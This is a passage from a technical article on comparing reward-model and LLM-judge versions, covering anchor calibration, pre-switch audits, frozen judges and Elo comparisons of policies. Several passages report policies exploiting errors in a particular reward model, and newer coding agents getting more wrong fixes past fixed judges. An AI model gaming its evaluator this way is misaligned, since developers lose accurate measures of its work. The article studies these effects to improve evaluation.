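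The same formula could link two reward model versions. Suppose two criteria have γ = 1 and difficulties of −1 and 1. If answer a passes the easier criterion half the time and answer c passes the harder criterion half the time, their adjusted scores τθ + α must be −1 and 1. Version A scores these answers at 0 and 2, which gives τ = 1 and α = −1. Version B scores them at 5 and 9, which gives τ = 0.5 and α = −3.5. Both versions' scores are now on the scale of the criteria, without any direct comparison between A and B.

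In the search data, τ varied about threefold between queries, from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th. Schmidt and colleagues also had 46 annotators grade documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 after the adjustment. Because τ is positive, the adjustment doesn't change the order of documents within a query, so it can't repair version C either.

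It also needs many answers. For each query in their main dataset, Schmidt and colleagues had 150 documents and five criteria, which gave them 750 combinations from which to estimate two constants. Four answers to a prompt would supply only 20. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that shared criteria could also calibrate judgments of chatbot answers, but their evidence comes from search. The same rater also has to apply the criteria throughout. If developers use a language model as the rater and later switch to a newer one, the scale of the criteria may shift too.

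### What changed when a newer LLM judge took over

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) measured such replacements. Its judges were language models prompted to score machine learning research proposals using a rubric, not Bradley-Terry reward models. Such a judge may give the same proposal a different score on a second reading, which a reward model normally doesn't. But the old and new judges scored the same fixed proposals, so any difference came from the judges and not from a changing policy.

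Zhang and Yang divide the changes into three classes. In an origin change, the scores shift but keep their order. In an order change, the new judge gives different weights to the qualities it scores. For example, suppose the old judge's score is twice an answer's correctness plus its brevity, and the new judge's is correctness plus twice brevity. An answer with 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity drops from 2 to 1, and an answer with 0 for correctness and 1 for brevity rises from 1 to 2. In a resolution failure, the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, and multiplying equal scores by any number leaves them equal.

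The table shows results for three families of open-weight models. Kendall's τ (not the scale τ above) measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Replacement | Average score, in standard deviations | τ between versions | τ when one version scores twice (old, new) | Share of the top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | 37% | 18% |
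| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 | 59% | 86% |

A pipeline that kept the best 30 percent of proposals would therefore have replaced 37 to 59 percent of its selection. If the two versions' rankings were unrelated, it would have replaced 70 percent. Part of the turnover is noise, because rescoring the proposals with the same judge also changed the selection, by 24 to 29 percent for the two Qwen judges. Zhang and Yang estimate that the change of version added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These estimates are rough, since they come from a second calculation in which total turnover was 34 to 52 percent rather than 37 to 59.

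A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the comparable noise floor is the disagreement between two training runs on the same data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained their networks with the same settings, 81 to 85 percent of pairs kept their order. Without ties, that equals a τ of 0.62 to 0.70, similar to the Qwen judges' agreement with themselves.

Zhang and Yang also tested how much of the disagreement between old and new scores a linear map could remove. Even when fitted to all the proposals in the pool, the map reduced the standard deviation of the differences by less than 8 percent, from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. Much of what remained for Qwen was probably noise, because the differences for individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 between two rounds of scoring. The correlation was 0.81 for Gemma, so its old and new judges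 gave consistently different scores to particular proposals, and the map corrected almost none of this.

The average shift was easier to correct. A line fitted to 40 to 80 randomly chosen anchor proposals typically removed 76 to 81 percent of Qwen's average shift on the other proposals. For Gemma, a line fitted to 80 anchors typically removed only 25 percent.

Zhang and Yang treat Gemma as an order change partly because the new judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A stretched scale can produce the same pattern, so this isn't strong evidence by itself. After correcting for the average, version B is also stricter than A on answer a and more lenient on d, even though both rank the answers in exactly the same order. The low rank correlation and the failure of the linear map are better evidence.

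Mistral's new judge gave 93 percent of proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific rationale for each one, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones at least as well as its predecessor's did. Rewording the rubric restored part of the spread in scores. The same judge didn't have this problem when it reviewed code, so a version that works on one kind of task may not work on another.

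A collapsed judge can also make a link look good. An isotonic map from old to new scores, fitted on 40 anchors, had an average error of only 0.10 points for Mistral, because it only had to predict the same number every time. The map's error was larger than the error from leaving the scores alone for both Qwen (0.85 versus 0.83) and Gemma (1.37 versus 1.01).

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judges, using 48 anchor proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary. Developers run three tests in the following order.

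| Class | Test on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of the new scores are identical, or sound and flawed proposals score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use the new judge |
| Order | τ between the versions is below the τ of each version with itself | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Origin | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Calibrate on the anchors |

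Zhang and Yang propose the thresholds as conventions, which they formalized after the data from the three replacements existed. They then froze the thresholds and tried the audit on two more pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's newer pro model was more lenient than its flash model by 0.42. The audit recommended calibration for both pairs. The two GPT judges disagreed on 33 percent of accept-or-reject decisions for 220 other proposals, and an isotonic map fitted on the anchors cut this to 19 percent.

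The order test looks too strict as written. On the anchors, τ between versions was below both same-version values for all three open-weight replacements and for the GPT pair, where it was 0.85 compared with 0.89 and 0.92. Anyone following the table exactly would have stopped before calibration in these four cases, although Zhang and Yang recommend it for the GPT pair and describe the Qwen replacement as mainly an origin change. I would pay more attention to how far τ falls than to whether it falls at all.

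### Choosing the anchors

Anchors whose scores are too similar leave the slope undetermined. Gemma's old judge gave all the anchors scores between 6 and 8. A line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of −11.67, so it would convert an old score of 4 to about −1.7. Applying the line to the remaining proposals increased the average error from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

More anchors of the same kind may not help. Suppose B's true scale is twice A's, so the correct slope is 0.5, and each version makes its own errors with a variance of 0.25. If the anchors' quality has a variance of 1 on A's scale, the mean-sigma slope, which is the ratio of A's standard deviation to B's, is √(1.25/4.25) = 0.54. If the variance is only 0.1, the slope is √(0.35/0.65) = 0.73, however many anchors there are, because errors make up a larger share of both versions' variance.

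By contrast, *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* recommends anchor questions of medium difficulty, because scores on them correlate best with scores on the whole test. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 language models by having a judge compare each model's answers with those of a single anchor model. With a middling anchor, the ranking correlated at 0.957 with the ranking from all possible pairings. With the strongest model, o3, as the anchor, the correlation was 0.818. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the results on those prompts couldn't show how the other models compared with each other.

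An anchor in the middle of the range is best when the only outcomes are pass and fail or win and loss, because a result that everyone shares is uninformative. Reward model scores aren't limited to two outcomes, and estimating a slope requires anchors at both ends of the scale. A linking set should therefore include bad, middling and excellent answers.

Anchors should also resemble the answers that developers want to compare. Cook and Eignor advise that anchors mirror the test in content and statistical properties and make up at least a fifth of its length. Zhang and Yang's anchors overstated Gemma's shift (0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 on the wider pool) and understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (0.45, compared with 0.73). For a reward model, anchors from the starting policy provide little information about much better answers, such as g and h.

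Developers can add each new policy's answers to the anchors if they can still score those answers with the old version. If they replace the anchors instead, they have to link each version to the one before, as *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* describes for successive exams. Errors then accumulate, so an independent error of 3 percent in each slope typically grows to about 9 percent after nine links. Keeping one set that every version scores lets developers link each version directly to the first.

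The meaning of anchors can also change. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives an example with five exam questions, three of which are equally hard for two groups once ability is taken into account. Raising one group's average ability by 0.8 in the model makes the fifth question look equally hard for both groups, but makes those three look as if they had shifted in the opposite direction. Both accounts fit the answers equally well, so statisticians usually choose between them by assuming that most questions haven't changed. That would be a poor assumption for a reward model if, for example, most anchors were flattering answers and the developers had retrained the model to stop rewarding flattery.

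Duolingo fits the difficulty of its English test questions separately for each quarter, and *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar assumption to link them. The method starts with a provisional mean-sigma link, removes the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and repeats this up to five times. The final link limits the influence of any remaining outliers. It is calculated 200 times with different plausible difficulty values, so that its uncertainty carries over to the results. The linked difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to the whole year.

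Removing outliers is riskier with reward models, because the outliers may be the answers that the new version ranks differently. If developers removed b and c from the anchors for version C, answers a and d would fit the link perfectly, hiding the swap. Developers should calculate the link from the remaining anchors but report the removed ones too.

Finally, anchors have to stay out of the training data. Several passes over comparisons that include the anchors could widen the margins between them more than other margins. If training doubled only the anchors' margins, the link would halve every score, including a policy's real lead over the anchors. Keeping the anchors out of the preference data may not be enough, since the base model could have been trained on them earlier. Qwen's new judge recognized 29 percent of the proposals by title, compared with 12 percent for the old one, and the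 shift in scores was 0.155 standard deviations larger for recognized proposals. These proposals were also older and better rated, so familiarity may not explain the larger shift.

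## How can progress be measured across reward-model versions?

Rescaling cannot make two reward-model versions agree on a pair of answers that they rank in opposite orders. To find out whether a policy has improved, developers need to compare policies while changing as little else as possible. Each of the four main designs for this comparison relies on something different staying the same.

| Design | What has to stay the same | Main weakness |
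|---|---|---|
| Score every saved policy with every version | The prompts and the saved answers | Doesn't show which version is right when they disagree |
| Keep one frozen judge | The judge, and how often it errs on each policy's answers | Later policies may write answers that it misjudges |
| Ask people to compare old and new policies | The raters and their guidelines | Costs money in every round |
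| Fit one rating per policy to all comparisons | The raters, and the opponents that link the policies | One number per policy may not fit the choices |

### A table of policies by versions

Suppose developers have saved three policies. Policies 1 and 2 always write answer c, and policy 3 always writes answer b. Every version of the reward model scores all three policies.

| Policy | Version A | Version B | Version C |
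|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained on A, writes c) | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 (trained on B, writes c) | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 (trained on C, writes b) | 1 | 7 | 9 |

During training, the developers see only the diagonal, where each version scores the policy it trained. Those scores are 2, 9 and 9. Both the policy and the version change from one diagonal cell to the next, so the apparent big gain and plateau may not reflect changes in the policy alone.

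Each row holds the policy fixed, so policy 2's rise from 2 under A to 9 under B comes entirely from the reward model. Policies can be compared within a column, where the version is the same. Policy 2 scores no higher than policy 1 under any of the three versions. From policy 2 to policy 3, the score falls by 1 under A and by 2 under B, but rises by 2 under C.

The table needs no human labels. Each round adds one column with the new version's scores for all the saved answers, and one row with the old versions' scores for the new policy's answers. Developers must therefore keep the old versions' weights.

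If two versions differ only in scale and prompt offsets, they rank any two policies in the same order, as long as both policies answer the same prompts.

However, the columns can disagree if a version stretches the scores unevenly, even when it ranks the answers the same way. Suppose one policy always writes c and another writes a and d equally often. Their average scores under version A are 2 and 1.5. A version that gave d a score of 6 and left the other scores alone would rank the answers as A does, but the averages would be 2 and 3. Developers can rule out this cause by measuring how often each version scores one policy's answer above the other's. Here d scores above c, and a scores below it, so the rate is 50 percent under both versions. If the rates differ, the versions order some answers differently.

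### Reading along a row

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) measured how much scores can change when different models score the same items, using scientific papers in place of policies. Twenty language models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, on the official form, which includes a rating from 1 to 4. The models were prompted judges rather than reward models, but they all received the same papers and instructions.

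Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62 percent of 183 randomly drawn papers 3 or 4, the two accept ratings. Opus 5.5, released about seven months later, gave those ratings to 10 percent of the same papers. It moved 95 papers from accept to reject and none from reject to accept. Anyone who tracked the quality of a research group's papers with the latest Opus model would have seen ratings drop sharply even if the quality hadn't changed.

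Much of this is a change of scale. The two versions also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, and their estimates for 57 papers had a rank correlation of 0.73. If each version accepts its own top 30 percent, the two agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they use their raw ratings. But a cutoff like this accepts 30 percent of any batch, so it can't show whether the papers got better.

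Part of the change isn't scale. Two runs of the same Opus version had rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 on another set of papers, well above 0.73. To locate the change, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' critiques of 79 papers, then had each version rate both sets without seeing the papers. The 51-point drop in acceptance on these papers splits into three parts:

- Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's lowered acceptance by 35 points.
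- Having the newer version rate the same critiques raised acceptance by 14 points.
- The remaining 30-point drop comes from leniency in the final verdict. Opus 4.6 accepted 65 percent of papers in its own reviews but only 28 percent when it rated its own stripped critiques. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14 and 7 percent.

The newer version wrote more damaging critiques but was more generous when it read a given critique. On a subset of 22 papers, it was the harsher reader when it could also see the paper, so calling it "stricter" is too simple. It also looked for different things. Opus 4.6 discussed novelty in 18 percent of its reviews, and later Claude models did so in 46 to 83 percent.

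### Has the scale changed, or the criterion?

Retraining a reward model can change its scale, so that it uses different numbers for the same judgments, or its criterion, so that it weights the qualities of an answer differently, as in the order changes that Zhang and Yang describe.

A new judge's scores might also differ from the old judge's because it has more factual knowledge. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both judges the same facts about each proposal, and the gap between their average scores changed by only 0.06 standard deviations.

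When two reward-model versions rank policies differently, the criterion may have changed between versions, the difference may be noise, or a policy may be exploiting one of the versions.

To check for noise, developers can again compare two training runs on the same data. If the two runs disagree about the policies as often as the two versions do, the disagreement between versions is weak evidence of anything beyond noise. Disagreement is likely to increase as policies improve, because good answers are harder to tell apart. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the final reward model predicted 74 percent of choices on data from the earliest model, but only 67 percent on data from the later RLHF policies.

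Exploitation should show up as an advantage on the diagonal, where each version scores the policy trained on it. In the table, version B scores its own policy 2 points above policy 3, and version C scores its own policy 2 points above policy 2. Offsets can't produce this pattern, since each difference is taken within one column. A changed criterion can also produce it, however. If new guidelines favor answers like b, a policy trained on version C will rightly write b and score well under C.

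A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons from the same round, helps explain why version C scores b above c. If the second model scores c above b, policy 3 has probably exploited an error specific to version C. If it also scores b higher, the preference for b comes from the data or from a mistake both models share. Bai and colleagues split their data this way and scored policies of seven sizes with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Policies trained on small reward models eventually did poorly according to the largest one.

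If the criterion really has changed, no single number measures progress. Policy 3 is worse than policy 2 by the old standard and better by the new one. Developers should report both results. Rescoring the old policies with the new reward model gives the result by the new standard, but it doesn't make the old standard wrong.

### Keeping one judge frozen

Developers can compare policies trained against different reward-model versions by scoring them all with the same frozen judge. The judge can be an old version of the reward model, a separate reward model or a prompted language model, as long as nobody trains a policy on its scores.

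In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built such a judge after the fact. They ran three rounds of RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and trained new reward models in each round. They then trained a "unified" reward model on equal amounts of data from all three rounds and used it to score all four policies, including the starting one. This is better than keeping the first round's reward model, which was not trained on answers from later policies. But each round's data came from the policy that entered the round, so the unified model was not trained on the final policy's answers. It also can't guide training, because its data aren't complete until the rounds are over.

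A judge's errors can change even when the judge stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of old and new coding agents on 250 software problems, where running tests shows whether a fix works. Three fixed language model judges assessed each pair. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two agents. In eight, the judge's assessments alone indicated an improvement that the test results couldn't establish.

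More capable agents tended to get more of their wrong answers past the judges. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct fixes and 20 percent of wrong ones. An agent that solves half the problems then has an acceptance rate of 55 percent. Now suppose a new agent also solves half, but its wrong fixes look more convincing and 40 percent of them pass. Its acceptance rate with the same judge is 65 percent, 10 points higher even though it solves no more problems.

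Correcting for the judge's known error rates can make this worse. The usual correction is

share solved = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate).

With the old agent's error rates, the new agent's estimate is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 64 percent, and the false gain rises from 10 to 14 points. Li found that reusing calibration from old agents raised the comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Developers should therefore check a frozen judge against fresh labels on both policies' current answers.

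A newer judge isn't necessarily a better one to freeze. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax language models, and a different judge came first on each of three datasets.

### Four simulated rounds with a gold judge

A frozen judge's scores are indisputable only when they define what counts as good. Wolf and colleagues met this condition in their simulation of iterated RLHF by using the gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to score the policies. They trained 410-million-parameter policies for four rounds, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions per round, and evaluated them on 2,000 other instructions. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

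One way to measure progress is to compare gold scores at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Divergence needs to be equal because a reward model with a larger scale can push the policy further in the same number of steps. A higher gold score then means that the policy moved in a better direction, not just further.

By this measure, the gains leveled off after three rounds. Training each reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest data or equal-sized samples from every round. Much of that advantage probably comes from having more data, since the pool in the fourth round is four times as large as a single round's data. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy couldn't recover once they had exploited a reward model, and their average gold score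 stayed below zero in rounds three and four.

The researchers also whitened the scores from each reward model and the gold model, then measured the distance between the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy. This distance fell at first during policy training but rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, especially in the first round. The statistic, however, compares two sets of scores without matching them answer by answer, so it would show no difference between the whitened scores of versions A and C, even though those versions score b and c differently.

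Wolf and colleagues tried training policies on the average score from all the past versions. With reward models of 70 million parameters, this was little better than using the latest version alone. With 160 million, both averaging and taking the lowest score from any version came close to the results from pooled data by the fourth round.

The paper describes whitening only for comparing distributions, and its ensemble formula is a plain mean of the raw scores. The weak result at 70 million parameters therefore doesn't show that averaging properly scaled versions would fail.

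### Llama 2 under three kinds of judge

Real projects have no gold judge. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model Llama 2, collecting new preferences every week. They used the latest reward model to choose among candidate policies within each round, and later had people evaluate the major versions.

Using the latest reward model this way scores every candidate with the same model, so its offset and overall scale don't affect the comparison. Exploitation of the reward model can still affect it, because reinforcement learning had optimized the candidates for scores much like the ones used to compare them. As a check, the researchers also scored policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets and saw no divergence between the two models' scores.

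Average scores still didn't show that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The researchers noticed this by reading its answers. Up to then, they had trained each version only on the best answers from its immediate predecessor. They fixed the problem by adding top answers from all earlier versions. A separate table for each kind of prompt would make such a loss easier to find.

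Their reward combined a helpfulness model and a safety model. An answer received its safety score if the prompt was sensitive or the safety score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. The researchers whitened the result afterwards, so the threshold applied to the unwhitened safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Retraining the safety model could change which answers fall below the 0.15 threshold. An answer with a raw score of −2 has a safety score of σ(−2) = 0.12 and falls below it. If a new version adds 1 to every raw score, the same answer gets σ(−1) = 0.27 and passes, so the policy is rewarded for the answer's helpfulness instead. Whitening can't undo this, because it happens after the threshold is applied. On a labeled test set, 89 percent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, and 55 percent of all unsafe answers fell below it. Developers could keep the 89 percent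 precision by using the same test set to choose a new threshold for each version.

To track progress, Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a fixed opponent, ChatGPT. The size of its lead depended on the judge.

| Judge | Llama 2 against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | Ahead on both helpfulness and safety after the third version |
| GPT-4 | A smaller lead, but a win rate above 60% for the latest version |
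| Human raters, helpfulness only | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

Without ties, the human win rate is 53 percent. The GPT-4 figure, which also excludes ties, looks more favorable, but the prompts differed. The model judges' evaluation used 584 helpfulness and 1,586 safety prompts, while the human evaluation used about 4,000 prompts with no coding or reasoning tasks. The researchers warned that their own reward model might favor Llama 2 because they had trained Llama 2 on it.

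### Comparing policies head to head

Ziegler and colleagues tracked progress by having people choose between answers from different policies. These choices don't depend on the offset or scale of any reward-model version. Touvron and colleagues got such comparisons without separate labeling by including answers from both the old and the new policy in the next round of preference collection.

Small gains take many comparisons to detect. Developers need about 2,400 comparisons for a 95 percent confidence interval to exclude an even split when the true win rate is 52 percent.

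Comparing each policy only with its predecessor leaves the total gain uncertain, but comparing every policy with the same fixed opponent solves this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) retrained a reward model and then a policy without new human labels. They measured how often each policy's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on 805 instructions, rather than comparing the two reward models' scores. The human win rate was 55.1 percent for ordinary RLHF and 57.4 percent for their best retrained policy. With one judgment per instruction, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

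Developers can also fit one rating per policy to all the comparisons together. The model is Bradley-Terry again, with whole policies as the items, and the usual unit is the Elo point:

P(policy i beats policy j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

If shared opponents link all the policies, the fit can predict a win rate even for two policies that were never compared directly. For example, if each of five new policies beats its predecessor 60 percent of the time, the fit predicts that the last one beats the starting policy 88 percent of the time.

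Bai and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the choices of crowdworkers, who saw one answer from each of two models at every turn of a chat. Several policies were often in use at once, so these comparisons linked their ratings on a common scale. The ratings rose during policy training but didn't match the gains predicted from the reward model's scores. The researchers traced much of the mismatch to the policy moving away from the reward model's training data, so the crowdworkers' choices are the better evidence here.

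Dai and colleagues fitted one set of ratings to GPT-4's choices and another to people's choices. Both sets rose clearly over the three rounds, but by different amounts.

| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in helpfulness | 245 Elo (80% win rate) | 364 Elo (89%) |
| Gain in harmlessness | 268 Elo (82%) | 238 Elo (80%) |

The gain in human ratings is about 1.5 times the gain in GPT-4's ratings for helpfulness but 0.9 times for harmlessness, so a single scale factor can't convert one judge's ratings into the other's.

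An opponent has to keep the same sampling settings as well as the same weights. Bai and colleagues found smaller rating differences between their baseline models than an earlier study had found between similar models. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models sampled words, but thought the crowdworkers might also have changed.

### When the raters change too

Human comparisons have the same weakness as reward model scores if the people or their instructions change between rounds. Suppose the first guidelines reward detail, and policy 2, which writes long answers, beats the terse policy 1 in 60 percent of comparisons. New guidelines then reward brevity, and policy 3 beats policy 2 by the same margin. A joint fit to both rounds predicts that policy 3 beats policy 1 in 69 percent of comparisons. But if policy 3 writes exactly the same answers as policy 1, the true figure is 50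 percent. A direct comparison between policies 1 and 3 would reveal the error.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their group of crowdworkers "was not held fixed" and probably got better at the task. The workers' expectations may also have risen as they got used to better models. Lang and colleagues took their win rates for ordinary RLHF from an earlier paper, so different people may have judged the old and new policies.

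New guidelines can change both the scale of the scores and the criterion they measure. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness separately from harmlessness, the workers agreed with each other 69 percent of the time, and 62 percent when they gave one overall preference. If every pair were equally clear, these rates would correspond to score margins of 1.44 and 1.05. A reward model trained on the separate judgments could therefore have scores about a third more spread out, and it would also measure something different.

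Developers can test for such changes by saving some pairs of answers and having each new group of raters judge them again. Suppose the old raters preferred policy 2's answers to policy 1's 60 percent of the time, and the new raters do so 55 percent of the time. With 2,000 judgments from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a 5-point drop is unlikely to be chance. If the log odds of preferring policy 2 have shrunk by the same factor for every kind of prompt, the new raters are probably noisier, and rescaling can correct for that. If the preference has reversed for some kinds of prompt, the new raters are applying a different criterion, and developers should have them judge the old policies again before claiming any progress.
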